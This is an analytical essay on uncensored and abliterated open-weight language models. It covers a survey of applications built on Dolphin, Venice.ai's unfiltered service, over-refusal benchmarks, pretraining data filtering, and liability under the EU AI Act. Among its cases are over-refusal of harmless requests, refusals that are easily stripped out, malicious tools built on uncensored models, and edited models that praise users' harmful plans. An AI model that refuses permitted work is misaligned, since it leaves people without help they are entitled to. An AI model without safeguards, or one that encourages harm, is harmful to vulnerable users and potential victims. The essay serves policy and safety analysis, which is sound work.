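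Composability works rather well in malicious applications, whose developers add a separate layer of values to a compliant model, as the proposal recommends, but choose harmful values. 10a Labs describes one GitHub user who maintains a hacking assistant and a malware generator, both built on a 2.6 version of Dolphin. The harmful purpose of these and similar malicious tools comes from the prompts, the attached tools and the interface, with no further change to the model.

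### What the count leaves open

10a Labs did not measure how many of the 1,643 applications have safeguards of their own. An ambiguous chatbot might pass every message through a guard model or send it straight to Dolphin, and 10a Labs counted both cases the same way. If the malicious applications have no safeguards and the classification is right, at most 75% of the total could have them, and the true share could be close to zero.

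The classification is uncertain. A single AI model sorted the repositories in one pass, and 10a Labs did not check the results against human judgement or estimate the error rate. A line or two in a security tool's description can determine whether it is classed as malicious or ambiguous, so the 25% figure could easily be off by a good deal. The survey probably also missed many applications described in Chinese, Japanese or Korean, because GitHub returns no more than 1,000 results per search. It covers only public repositories and leaves out private code, self-hosted systems and the Chinese sites ModelScope and Gitee.

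A repository is also not the same as a service. GitHub users give stars to projects they like, and the applications had about 11,600 stars in total, an average of seven each. The 109 applications built on models from one maker, huihui-ai, had 4,264 of those stars. Most of the others are probably obscure, and some may never have had a user besides their author.

Many deployers have no public to protect, such as a security tester who runs a tool against their own company's network or a student who sorts private notes with a document program. The missing layer matters most where strangers can type to the model. That may include the 110 applications, about 7% of the total, whose repositories mention the messaging service Telegram. Telegram bots let people use uncensored models that they could not install themselves.

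The survey's search method may also make deployers look less careful than they are. A developer who adds a strict filter to Dolphin has little reason to advertise the result as uncensored. Searching for model names should catch some of these applications, but only those whose developers name the model.

For a direct test, researchers could search the code of applications that serve other people for calls to a guard model or safety rules in the system prompt. They could also send the same set of harmful requests to running services and count how many they answer. Both checks are worth doing because the code may contain a filter that is switched off or a system prompt that doesn't work.

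### Whether the advice reaches the deployer

Hartford gave his advice about adding a layer on model cards, but many deployers get a model from someone other than its maker. The originals in the survey have an average of 2.4 repackaged copies each. Three accounts made 52% of the copies, and 10a Labs found that only 24% of the people who make uncensored models also repackage them. The advice therefore reaches these deployers only if people who did not write it pass it on.

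Some of a card's text does carry over to re-uploads. Triangle104's *Dolphin-Mistral-24B-Venice-Edition-Q4_K_M-GGUF* refers readers to the original card and then repeats its introduction, including the makers' goal of creating the "most uncensored version" of a Mistral model. Another account's re-upload of Dolphin Mistral 24B Venice Edition includes the same passage. Triangle104's account has since disappeared from Hugging Face, but other copies of such models remain. If a maker later added better advice to the original card, it would not reach the people using those copies.

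Companies that host models for developers write their own descriptions, and these vary more. OpenRouter's *Dolphin Llama 3 70B* (2024), a listing on a marketplace where developers rent models from many providers, keeps the warning and states that the model "requires an external alignment layer for ethical use". The host's summary in Featherless' *Dolphin-Llama2-7b* (2023) calls the model suitable for applications "where a customizable alignment layer is intended", which turns Hartford's precaution into a selling point. OpenRouter's *Venice* (2025), a listing for a newer Dolphin model, presents the missing safety layers as a feature for "advanced and unrestricted use cases".

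OpenRouter still carried the advice in the summer of 2024, about six months before Hartford and colleagues left it off the Dolphin 3.0 card. This suggests that copying between pages was not the main reason the advice became less common, though a handful of pages can't show how often it is kept. Even where a model card includes the advice, a developer who installs Dolphin through Ollama with one command from a project's instructions may never open the card.

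### Venice.ai and Dolphin's own chatbot

Venice.ai is the most developed commercial service that 10a Labs found. It offers 144 models for text, images, video and audio, including mainstream ones such as GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. It also commissioned the Dolphin team to make an uncensored version of a 24-billion-parameter Mistral model. According to an investor presentation in Dolphin's name, Venice has commissioned four models. dphn describe their roleplay model, which is made to refuse as little as possible, as the new default for all Venice users.

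Venice's selling point is its lack of restrictions. OpenRouter's *New Privacy-Focused Provider Drop*, which announces the two companies' partnership, advertises that the model refuses 2.2% of requests, compared with 71% for Claude and 64% for GPT-4o-mini, but doesn't explain which requests were used in the comparison. It also promises "no server-side storage or filtering".

Venice does have a layer, but it consists of default system prompts "designed to ensure uncensored and natural model responses", according to *Introduction*, Venice's reference page for developers. Venice adds a developer's own system prompt after these defaults. If the Catholic charity built its advice service on Venice and told the model to decline certain questions, its rules would come after instructions written for nearly the opposite purpose, unless it turned off Venice's prompts. 10a Labs found 77 GitHub repositories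 that use Venice's service or its Dolphin model, including chatbots, coding assistants and at least one imitation of WormGPT, a chatbot marketed to criminals.

Venice applies some safeguards, mostly to images. Its *Introduction* lists labels that the service can attach to blurred images, images that contain minors and content that breaks its policies. The last label may also apply to text. In *Venice incorrectly flagging image prompts as inappropriate when using Z-Image Turbo only*, an anonymous user complained that one image model blocked requests even though the user had described the subject as an adult. The message said that the model was tuned for adult content and could not make images that might include children. If the report is accurate, Venice has made an ordinary value judgement by accepting some false alarms to prevent sexual images of children.

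Other controls belong to the customer or to another company. *How do I disable the Mature Filter?*, a Venice help page, explains that users with a paid Pro account can switch that filter off. *Why are my videos being blocked?* attributes blocked videos to the policies of outside models such as OpenAI's Sora and Google's Veo, which it says Venice does not control.

For text, a customer has asked Venice to build roughly the layer that Hartford once recommended. *Expanding "Safe Venice" Mode to Include LLM Inputs/Outputs*, a post on the company's feedback board, proposes filters for violence, hate speech, drugs and discussions of suicide, with strict, moderate and off settings. Organisations could set defaults for everyone using their accounts. The customer argues that this would attract business customers. Venice lists the idea as "Backlog".

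A commenter on that post objected in February 2025 that Venice would have to read every prompt, which would defeat the privacy it promises. This is partly right, because privacy rules out keeping logs for people to review, which is how many companies discover misuse. But the chat model already processes every prompt to answer it, and a guard model could check the same text without storing it. Without logs, though, a private service would struggle to find out what the guard model misses.

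Hartford could reply that Venice is a host choosing its own alignment, as he said hosts should. That defends composability well but not his concession, because Venice is about as close as uncensored models have come to the popular public chatbot he had in mind. Dolphin's *Whitepaper · Vision*, which sets out the project's plans, puts Venice's audience at over a million users who send about 60,000 prompts an hour. Dolphin has a reason to make its partner look large, but Venice would still be a public service with a tenth of that usage.

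Dolphin runs a public web chat and Telegram bot that offer its models with 8 and 24 billion parameters. Its whitepaper repeats Hartford's essay almost word for word, including his concession about public chatbots, and states that Dolphin's ultimate goal is to compete with ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini as a household name. The whitepaper mentions that the web chat and bot can read linked web pages and that users can report faulty answers, which helps catch owners of computers on Dolphin's network who run a different model from the one requested. It doesn't mention a content filter for either service. A filter could exist without appearing in a whitepaper, but it would be odd to leave out after endorsing the principle.

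One model in the whitepaper, Dolphin S1, comes closer to the original proposal. Dolphin describes its level of alignment as "steerable", meaning the developer sets it with each request. A deployer could in principle get a cautious model and a compliant one from the same weights, without training an adapter or running a filter. Deployers would then lose the excuse that adding a layer is too much work. But Dolphin doesn't expect much demand for caution from users. It writes that most people would not turn on "blanket censorship" in their AI chat if they had the choice. That leaves room for demand for some restraint, since someone might dislike blanket censorship and still want a chatbot that won't coach a suicidal teenager. The remark does suggest that Dolphin sees being able to go without a layer as the main attraction.

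### Firms with a reputation to lose

Defenders of the proposal can reasonably argue that a bank or hospital building on an open-weight model will add controls, because one bad reply could drive away customers and end up in the newspapers. It will also keep its code private, so a search of GitHub will miss it and instead find hobby projects and people who want attention for having no limits.

AI Dungeon, a commercial game in which players write stories with a language model, uses such controls. According to its guidebook, the company sends the model's output to an outside firm, Hive, which scores it for safety. If a passage doesn't meet the threshold the player has set, the game generates a different one or reports a problem. The company admits that it had not handled harmful material well in the past and says this is why it looked for a specialist. It bought the safety layer from another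 company, much as Abliteration hopes its customers will buy its Policy Gateway.

The defenders are also right that counting applications can mislead, because one careful company with a million customers matters more than a thousand abandoned projects. It would be fairer to count conversations, and most conversations with uncensored models could have safeguards even if most applications did not.

But defenders can't see the private systems either. A missing record doesn't show that a bank has installed a filter, since companies that neglect safeguards also keep their code private. Venice, the large service that is visible, advertises that it does not filter text. Counting by conversations would therefore hurt the defenders' case unless the hidden companies are numerous, careful, and using uncensored models. The companies most likely to add a layer may be the least likely to need such a model.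 A bank, for example, has little reason to choose a model without refusals and then pay to put them back when it could start from Meta's ordinary release.

AI Dungeon and Venice also both let customers adjust the controls. A player who dislikes gore can ask for less of it, and a paying Venice user can turn the Mature Filter off. Settings like these protect people from things they don't want to see, but they do little to stop somebody who wants help hurting another person, because that user will choose the weakest setting. Hartford's examples of what a public chatbot should resist, bombs and methamphetamine, are mostly requests of the second kind.

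In 2023, makers were releasing models such as Wizard-Vicuna-30B-Uncensored as demonstrations, with warnings that they might produce harmful output. Lambert doubted that warnings would suffice, and wrote in Interconnects that "people will still deploy these models" once they became capable enough. He noted that most users of open models at the time were small companies trying out an idea, and he worried that fast-moving businesses would pick models from leaderboards without knowing the finer points of their training.

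He was right that people would deploy them, as the 1,643 applications and Venice's customers show. It is still unclear whether most deployers do so without any safeguards. His picture of the hurried business fits the survey fairly well if we replace the leaderboard with Ollama's registry. The applications multiplied when installation became easy, but developers still have to know about a protective layer and decide to add it separately.

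Lambert suggested adding tests of bias, fairness or alignment to the popular leaderboards, so that businesses would at least see what they were choosing. He also thought Hugging Face should offer RLHF as a service, to make a model safer before its maker uploads it, though he admitted this would be technically hard. A reader replied that makers who objected would host their models elsewhere. The reader also doubted that anyone who calls a model "uncensored" adds a disclaimer for any reason except legal liability. That seems unfair to Hartford, who explained at some length why he wanted a separate layer. But Hartford could not accept Lambert's RLHF suggestion without giving up part of the proposal, because Hugging Face would then be choosing some of the model's values before any deployer saw it.

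## What built-in refusals cost and prevent once weights are public

If a deployer adds no safeguards, the only restraint on a model is whatever its developer left in the weights. Hartford argues that this restraint does more harm than good. It hinders novelists and curious readers, he says, but keeps very little from dangerous people because the pretrained model contains the information anyway.

### How researchers measure over-refusal

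Researchers usually measure unnecessary refusals by sending a model harmless requests that look risky and counting how many it declines. XSTest, from 2023, pairs safe requests with unsafe ones of similar structure, so a model that reacts only to alarming words does badly. OR-Bench, from 2024, uses harmless requests that resemble dangerous instructions.

Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, gave these and two other tests to 21 open-weight instruct models and had two language models classify the replies. They calculated two rates:

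over-refusal rate = harmless requests refused / all harmless requests

harmful compliance rate = harmful requests given an unsafe answer / all harmful requests

The table has their results on OR-Bench for five of the models.

| Model | Over-refusal (%) | Harmful compliance (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Airavata 7B | 40.7 | 11.7 |
| Llama 3 8B | 11.1 | 0.3 |
| Falcon 3 7B | 9.5 | 0.0 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.8 | 0.2 |
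| DeepSeek-R1 7B | 0.3 | 29.7 |

Llama 3 refused one harmless request in nine, which is the behaviour Hartford complains about. When a user asked for help with a website about debatable topics and freedom of speech, it replied that it could not create one. Qwen2.5 almost never refused harmless requests, and it gave even fewer unsafe answers than Llama. Airavata, an Indian model, did badly on both measures. Across all 21 models, the rates of over-refusal and unsafe answers had practically no correlation (−0.03). A moderate relationship could go undetected in a sample this small, but Qwen's result shows that a developer can build in refusals without much over-refusal. Qwen's refusals are not very robust, however, since it often complied with the disguised requests that Mou and colleagues used.

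These rates are higher than users would see in everyday use, because the test requests were chosen to look dangerous. On a set of mostly harmless prompts drawn from Wikipedia, Llama 3 refused 2.8%. The models behind these rates date from 2023 to early 2025. *Towards Safer Large Reasoning Models by Promoting Safety Decision-Making before Chain-of-Thought Generation* (2026) tested somewhat newer models, which reason in writing before they answer, and reports that most over-refuse markedly after safety training. One training method made them reliably decline harmful requests but also many more harmless ones. Another avoided refusing harmless requests but gave limited protection against harmful ones. Adding safety training to a particular model can therefore involve a trade-off, even though comparisons between different companies' models don't show one.

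Over-refusal also affects some people more than others. Llama 3.1 declined 16% of the harmless prompts that mentioned Jewish people. In one case, with no apparent benefit to anyone, Llama 3 refused to respond to a user who wrote that they loved their people and were proud to be Jewish, on the grounds that its reply might seem discriminatory.

### Novelists, security testers and nurses

Refusals are a problem for fiction because a murder scene contains much the same words as a threat. A novelist can often get past a refusal by explaining the context, so the usual result is lost time and irritation. Translators and language learners have similar trouble. *Beyond Over-Refusal* (2025) describes one model that declined a harmless translation and another that went along with a language lesson for several turns and then refused a safe request. The problem is worse for a publisher who builds a product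 on such a model, because its customers will encounter the refusals and may not know how to get around them.

Security work gives Hartford a stronger argument, because people who defend computer systems need to know how to attack them. Noam Schwartz, who runs the AI security company Alice, said in NPR's report *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* that models without guardrails are useful for cybersecurity research and catching bad actors. Samuel Hunter, a scientist at a counterterrorism research centre in Nebraska, added that police could use them to simulate terrorist attacks.

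A company can also serve these users by privately giving them a more capable or less restricted model. Anthropic first released Claude Mythos Preview, a model that can build complete cyberattacks on its own, only to trusted defenders. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that these defenders found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. This works well for organisations that Anthropic trusts, but it doesn't help an independent tester in a country Anthropic doesn't serve. It also concentrates power in the way that Weidmann, who wrote Heretic, objects to.

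Medical questions are difficult because their wording often doesn't reveal why someone is asking. A nurse who asks what dose of a painkiller is fatal needs the number, but someone planning suicide might type the same sentence. However well a model is trained, it can't tell the two apart from that sentence alone. A hospital that deploys the model knows who its users are, though, and can safely allow the answer. Deployers' knowledge of their users is probably the best argument for letting them decide what to allow, and it applies to much security work too.

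Refusing to answer historical questions can amount to political censorship, as with Qwen's refusals to discuss the Tiananmen crackdown. Few people outside the Chinese government would say this prevents harm.

### Whether harmlessness training makes models less capable

Training a model to refuse could also reduce its general ability, which would affect every request, not only the ones it refuses. In experiments by Mou and colleagues, the loss depended heavily on the training method, and adapters did far less damage than full fine-tuning on safety examples alone. When researchers at Microsoft removed GPT-4o's refusals, its score on general conversation hardly changed. This is only weak evidence that refusal training had done little damage, because removing refusals doesn't necessarily repair damage from the original training.

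Researchers now worry more about reasoning models. *Safety for Whom?* (2026), a paper on controlling when models refuse, cites *Safety Tax*, whose subtitle states that safety alignment makes large reasoning models "less reasonable". One way to limit such losses is to train ability and safety separately. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), Beam's developers trained one copy of their pretrained model for ability and another for safety, then used both as teachers for the final model. Measuring how much the safety teacher reduced the final model's ability would require comparing it with a version of Beam trained by the ability teacher alone.

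On present evidence, over-refusal is the larger of the two problems, and a careful developer can keep both fairly small. Hartford's premise is therefore weaker as a claim about refusals in general, but it is still a fair complaint about particular models, including Llama, which many people build on.

### How little a removable refusal prevents

Defenders of uncensored models have a very good argument that built-in refusals bring little benefit once weights are public. Anyone with modest skill and a small budget can undo the refusals, so they stop few determined users. Safety researchers agree that the refusals are easy to undo. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* describes the safeguards in released weights as relatively easy to remove. In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) add that users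 can trivially switch off separate filters, and that enough further training can undo any model's safeguards. They write that developers can at most hope to make removal burdensome.

Lambert reached a similar view in October 2023, when he wrote in Interconnects' *Undoing RLHF and the brittleness of safe LLMs* that safety in published weights was a "hollow" approach that protects companies from liability and does little against malicious use. He had expected getting around Llama 2's safety training to take months of research, but new papers had just shown that it was far easier. He attributed this to developers using thousands of times less computing power for safety training than for pretraining, which puts reversing it within other people's means. He no longer cared much whether open weights had a safety filter, because "the stuff that matters happens downstream", with whoever runs the model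 and serves it to people.

He still thought Meta should release its models with built-in refusals. He argued that Meta needs safe models for its own products, so it has to do the safety research anyway, and that if someone else removes the refusals, the result is clearly no longer Meta's model. Both reasons would hold even if the refusals prevented no harm.

His essay therefore helps Hartford less than the word "hollow" suggests. If refusals are easy to remove, keeping them in a published model burdens skilled users very little. Most of the burden falls on people who use the model as released, and any benefit must also come from how refusals affect those people.

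### The argument from defaults

Critics of uncensored releases argue that a single refusal may stop, or at least slow, someone who is angry, drunk, fifteen or in despair. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, acknowledges that many users have neither the skill nor the incentive to remove safeguards, but says that highly motivated malicious users remain a concern. It also says that hosting sites can significantly hinder casual bad actors by taking down a dangerous model, even though copies survive elsewhere.

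The argument can be written as a product:

harmful answers prevented = harmful requests × share the model refuses × share of refused users who give up

Suppose a model receives 1,000 harmful requests and refuses 80% of them. If 60% of the people it refuses give up, the refusals prevent 480 harmful answers. If an uncensored version is available with one command and only 10% give up, they prevent 80. The 60% and 10% are invented, and knowing how many people really give up would settle much of this dispute.

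The example also shows a circularity in the defenders' argument. They argue that refusals are useless because people can easily get a model without them, but this is easy partly because Hartford and others publish such models ready-made. Each release makes one available to people who would not have altered a model themselves.

That step has become much easier since 2023. In its May 2026 report, NPR counted over 6,000 abliterated models on Hugging Face, up from about 600 in 2024. These uploads probably include many repackaged copies, so the number of distinct models has grown less, and the number of users is unknown. According to Schwartz, making one used to require a senior employee at a leading laboratory but now takes an internet connection and a laptop that costs about $400. With Heretic, it can take a few minutes.

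The evidence of what people then do with these models is anecdotal. The report mentions accounts on X that used them to make pornography, which is legal in most places. It also mentions someone in a pro-ISIS chat room who claimed to have used an "uncensored" AI to research explosives for an attack on Trump Tower, and a cybercrime forum user who wanted to make scam calls with AI and was advised to use Heretic. The explosives claim is a boast, and the forum user may not have followed the advice. Better evidence will be hard to get because the models run on private computers.

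Hunter worried more about encouragement than about information. He described abliterated models with a "bubbly persona" that congratulate a user on the idea of making a bomb, and he imagined the effect on somebody with no other social contact. This too is one researcher's observation, and he did not count how often it happens or compare the edited models with the originals. It is plausible, though, because instruct models learn an eager, supportive manner, and removing the refusals leaves that manner in place. In Fafuła's experiment with share prices, the edited models even became more optimistic.

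Weidmann's comparison of models with search engines works for a chemistry student who wants a fact, but it works badly for the person Hunter has in mind, because a search engine returns a list of pages, not praise for the user's plan. Weidmann's argument about power is stronger, because he can make it while accepting that some people will misuse unrestricted models. He is now working to keep Heretic available in case the hosting sites take abliterated models down.

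A more practical objection to the argument from defaults is that refusals in open weights probably protect few vulnerable people on their own laptops. A distressed teenager is much more likely to open ChatGPT than to install a model, and people who install one have already shown some persistence. Refusals matter more in applications such as Telegram bots, whose developers often choose whatever model is easiest to install and whose users never learn which one it is. A model with refusals gives those users some protection even if the developer never thought about safety.

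Ordinary refusals are also far from reliable, even in services that companies can monitor. NPR notes that people have used popular chatbots with refusals to plan mass violence, and that some parents accuse these chatbots of encouraging their children to harm themselves.

### Whether the information has to be in the base model

Hartford's remark that the pretrained model already contains the dangerous facts was true of LLaMA and is still true of most models. But a model contains them only because its developers trained it on text that includes them, and developers could leave that text out.

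O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tested this on biology that could help someone make a biological weapon. They used relatively harmless questions as a stand-in for the dangerous knowledge, and filtered the training text as follows:

1. A program searched every document for terms from a list compiled from about 24,000 biology papers. Some 92% of the documents had fewer than two of these terms and stayed in.
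2. In the stricter version, the program removed all the others. In the milder version, during the last part of training, a small language model first checked whether each suspicious document was really about the dangerous topics, and kept it if not.

They then trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on the filtered and unfiltered text. The filtered models did no better than chance on the dangerous biology when they had to judge possible answers one at a time. They did as well as the unfiltered model on general knowledge and common sense. The filtering took less than 1% of the computing used for training.

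The filtered models still fell short of the unfiltered one after O'Brien and colleagues retrained them on about 300 million tokens of the missing biology, over ten times as much retraining as earlier safeguards had withstood. Further training on unrelated Wikipedia text had no effect on the filtered models, though it quickly undid a rival safeguard.

Filtered models could still use dangerous information if somebody put it into the conversation, and none of the defences O'Brien and colleagues tried withstood this combined with retraining. They reply that if an ordinary search can find the information, the person could have found it without the model. The low cost of retraining is a more serious problem. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, estimate that the computing for one of those long retraining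 runs costs about $50.

Maiwald and colleagues tested filtering on models that learn from protein sequences instead of text. Leaving out viral proteins made the models worse at predicting the effects of mutations in viruses, and the damage grew with model size, up to 3 billion parameters. Performance on other proteins hardly changed. Retraining on the missing sequences restored the lost ability for at most about $80, even in the largest model. Maiwald and colleagues already had those sequences, whereas someone who wanted to restore the knowledge left out in *Deep Ignorance* would first have to collect suitable text. Making the research dataset and its tests had cost over $200,000. The protection from filtering seems to depend mainly on how hard the missing material is to get.

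Results with larger models are mixed. Casper and colleagues report that filtering was ineffective when OpenAI applied it to gpt-oss, and suspect that the details of the filter matter. It is also unclear whether developers can remove knowledge of attacking computers without losing knowledge of defending them. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) describes filtering as hard to get right for such dual-use information but safer than relying on safeguards added later. Developers often filter out other kinds of content. Beam's developers removed sexual content and personal data from the training text, and plan to add filters for individual harms.

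Filtering is also poorly suited to many harms. O'Brien and colleagues found that models trained on text filtered for toxic content did not consistently resist attempts to make them behave badly. They suspect that filtering can keep a model from learning precise knowledge, which comes from a small share of documents, but not from picking up general tendencies such as being abusive or going along with harmful requests. Writing a fraudulent email or encouraging a suicidal person takes no rare knowledge, so Hartford's remark about information doesn't apply to such harms, which depend on whether the model will help.

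Hartford could accept filtered pretraining more easily than built-in refusals. If a model's training data contained nothing about weaponising viruses, the publisher could leave out refusals on that subject at much less risk. A deployer with a good reason, such as a vaccine laboratory, could supply the missing documents in the conversation. But the original developer would still decide what information everyone else's models contain, and Hartford objects to developers making that kind of decision about values.

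### Harm beyond what other tools already allow

How dangerous an uncensored release is depends on what people could have done without it. Kapoor and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, call the difference marginal risk, meaning the additional harm from open models compared with existing technology, closed models or some other baseline. They propose six steps for assessing it. For fraudulent emails, an analyst would:

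1. say who would send the emails, and how
2. establish how much of this fraud happens already
3. list existing defences, such as spam filters, which catch emails whether a person or a model wrote them
4. look for evidence that open models add to the fraud
5. consider how easily defences could improve
6. state the assumptions and uncertainties

Kapoor and colleagues applied the steps to seven earlier studies of different risks and found that most had skipped at least one. They concluded that those studies were insufficient to show that open models increase the risk, but stressed that this doesn't make them wrong. For biological weapons, they cited two experiments in which language models did not help significantly more than internet access. Those experiments date from early 2024 and are weak evidence about current models. For fake sexual images of real people, Kapoor and colleagues thought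 open models had clearly made the problem worse.

They also see a benefit in open models letting more people decide what behaviour is acceptable, which is close to Hartford's first reason. But in their account, the original developer may set the initial behaviour and others then change it. This is an argument for releasing the weights, which a developer can do with refusals built in.

The risk an uncensored fine-tune adds depends on the baseline, meaning what its user could do without it. A skilled criminal could remove the refusals from the ordinary release, so another uncensored model like Dolphin adds almost no risk. It adds more for someone who doesn't know how to do that and would otherwise have a model that refuses. Each new release also becomes part of the baseline for the next. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that small increases in marginal risk can add up to a substantial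 one, and thousands of uncensored models, each adding little to the ones before, are a good example.

The baseline also rises as ordinary open models become more capable. According to the same report, the best open models are less than a year behind the best closed ones. GLM-5.3 has since come close to Claude Mythos Preview at building working attacks on software. It succeeded in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Mythos Preview (Blanco, 2026, *GLM-5.3*).

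### Attackers who use open models

*China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026) reports that Z.ai, the developer of GLM-5.3, delayed publishing the model's weights for safety reasons and described protections including training to reject malicious tasks, screening of risky requests and monitoring. Anyone who downloads the weights can run the model without the screening and monitoring. Fasano and colleagues at Anthropic found that simple techniques got past the model's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time in simulated tests. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and benefits from the comparison with its own models, which resisted the same techniques. If the figures are about right, though, the uncensored version that Abliteration sells saves an attacker only a little effort.

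Blanco reports that on 6 October 2026, more than a month after Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3, Lambert noted that nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to the model. Lambert thought this weakened the case for banning open models. It does somewhat, but victims can seldom tell which model an attacker used, so the absence of public cases is limited reassurance.

By late November there was evidence of harm from AI-assisted attacks in general. In its blog post *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported a marked rise in these attacks since September. According to Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, the agency attributed the lower cost of attacks largely to widely available hacking frameworks, combined with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". The resellers provide illicit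 access to models that run on someone else's servers.

These attacks aren't evidence against uncensored models in particular, because the agency's account doesn't separate those models from the many cheap open ones released with their refusals intact. The account also doesn't show that refusals are useless, since attackers stopped by a refusal would not appear among the incidents. The agency found that the attackers' tools gave them more speed, scale and persistence, but no new capability. It also judged that standard security practice, which works whichever model the attacker runs, would prevent nearly everything it had seen.

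## Who is responsible when no layer is added

Someone who uses a chat model to break into a hospital's computers is to blame for the break-in, whichever model they used. Hartford likewise holds people responsible for everything they do with his models. The card for QuixiAI's *WizardLM-30B-Uncensored* warns that the model has no guardrails and that users are responsible for what they do with it, as they would be with a knife, gun, lighter or car. It also says that publishing the model's output is the same as publishing one's own words, and that the publisher can't blame the model.

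The rule about publishing is sound, because a blogger who posts a false accusation written by a model has made that accusation. But "you" on a model card means whoever downloads the file. If a business downloads it, the people who type to its chatbot have probably never seen the card.

### Knives, guns, lighters and cars

The law treats the four objects differently. The knife supports Hartford's argument best, since its maker has few duties beyond making it properly, although British shops may not sell one to a child. Guns also support his argument, because a 2005 US federal law protects manufacturers and dealers from most lawsuits over crimes committed with their guns. Licensed dealers must still run background checks on buyers, however. Carmakers must meet crash standards and recall faulty cars, and drivers need a licence and usually insurance, so that victims get paid.

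Hartford's lighter example weakens his case. Since 1994, American regulations have required disposable lighters to be hard for young children to light. Most buyers are adults, who find the safety catch a small nuisance and could remove it with pliers. The catch still works because a four-year-old who finds a lighter won't remove it. Refusals in open weights are also easy to remove and mainly affect people who would never try. Hartford could reply that child-resistant lighters still do everything adults need, while some models' refusals block legitimate uses.

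The comparison to a knife also fails because a model can recommend a dose or praise a lonely man's harmful plan. Someone who follows a model's bad advice hasn't misused the model, and in other settings we don't put all the blame on the person who was misled. A pharmacist who names the wrong dose, for example, is still responsible even though the customer took the pills.

Hartford would do better to compare his models with books. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people relied on an encyclopedia, ate poisonous mushrooms and needed liver transplants. A US appeals court held that the publisher was not liable, because product liability law covers physical objects and not the ideas in a book. But the court distinguished books from aeronautical charts, which other courts had treated as products because pilots use them much as they use a compass. A chatbot has something in common with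 both, since it produces text as a book does but also answers one person's question about what to do next.

### GPT-4's defence of user responsibility

Hartford gives a longer defence of the rule in *GPT-4's rebuttal to Uncensored Models*, but he wrote only the introduction and two requests to GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model. He asked it to rebut his 2023 essay, and then to argue against its own rebuttal. In the introduction, he finds some validity on both sides but calls his own argument "stronger and, of course, correct".

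GPT-4's rebuttal to the toaster comparison is that AI, unlike a toaster, can affect a whole society and so needs some form of accountability. Its counter-rebuttal is that responsibility lies with users. On this view, people can misuse the internet too, and the remedy is to teach responsible use and punish misuse while leaving the technology alone. The police should deal with extremists. Society treats driving the same way, setting rules and holding people accountable for breaking them rather than stopping everyone from using cars.

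Punishment works reasonably well against a fraudster the police can find, but it does nothing for a user who has harmed himself. The driving example also supports the other side, because many car rules bind manufacturers and apply before anyone has an accident. The example is GPT-4's, but Hartford's card also uses the car.

### When a fine-tuner becomes a provider

The European Union's AI Act puts duties on the "provider" of a general-purpose model, roughly whoever develops it and supplies it on the EU market under their own name as part of a commercial activity, even free of charge. The European Commission (2025) explains in its July guidelines that uploading a model to a public repository can count as supplying it, and that the developer, not the hosting site, is then the provider. Meta is therefore the provider of Llama. Someone who removes Llama's refusals becomes the provider of the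 new version only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk (the large-scale dangers of the most advanced models).

The Commission's indicative test is whether the modification used more than a third of the computing that trained the original model. For a model of a given size, computing is roughly proportional to the amount of training text. Meta trained Llama 3.1 8B on about 15 trillion tokens, so a fine-tuner would need about 5 trillion to reach the threshold. That is 500 times as many as 10 billion, a generous estimate for fine-tuning. Abliteration, which edits the finished weights, requires far less computing than fine-tuning.

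The Commission has a fallback for fine-tuners who don't know the original figure and can't estimate it. For a model without systemic risk, the threshold is then a third of 10²³ operations. Training takes about six operations per parameter per token:

6 × (8 × 10⁹ parameters) × (10¹⁰ tokens) = 4.8 × 10²⁰ operations

That is about one seventieth of the fallback threshold. A typical uncensored fine-tune clearly fails both versions of the test. The European Commission's *General FAQ* confirms that most fine-tuning will not make anyone a provider.

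Computing is a poor measure of this change. The Commission chose it because a modification that uses that much computing should change the model significantly, but removing refusals can change a model's behaviour a great deal with very little computing. Hacker and Holweg, in *The regulation of fine-tuning*, propose also testing whether the modification introduces or amplifies risks. An uncensored version of a capable model could well meet that test. Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models*, written for the Commission's research centre, also look at changes in behaviour.

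The Commission could move in this direction, since its general test already mentions systemic risk and it expects its approach to change with the technology. The guidelines also aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

Even so, a fine-tuner who became a provider would not usually have to restore refusals. The duties would cover only the modification, and would mainly be to document it, have a copyright policy and summarise the new training data. Free and open-source releases are exempt from much of the documentation. Only providers of models with systemic risk have to assess and reduce that risk. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026). These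 powers pose little risk to a typical maker of uncensored models.

### A ban that requires built-in safeguards

For one kind of harm, EU law now does the opposite of what Hartford recommends. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (European Parliament and Council, 2026) amended the AI Act to ban systems that make child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. The provisions, quoted in Jarovsky's *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (2026), have applied since 2 December 2026.

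The ban covers systems intended to make such material. It also covers systems that lack adequate safeguards when such output is a foreseeable and reproducible result "without requiring significant technical modification". The provider has to take foreseeable misuse into account and correct reported misuse. A deployer breaks the ban only by using the system to make such material, so the provider must add the safeguards before release and can't leave them to the deployer. Fines go up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. For small companies, the lower of the two applies.

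The ban matters much more for image generators than for Dolphin. It covers images, video, audio and similar material, so a text model will rarely fall under it. It also applies to AI systems, and a file of weights by itself is arguably only a component of one. But a service such as Venice, which offers image and video models, has to consider it.

### Who pays for defective software in Europe

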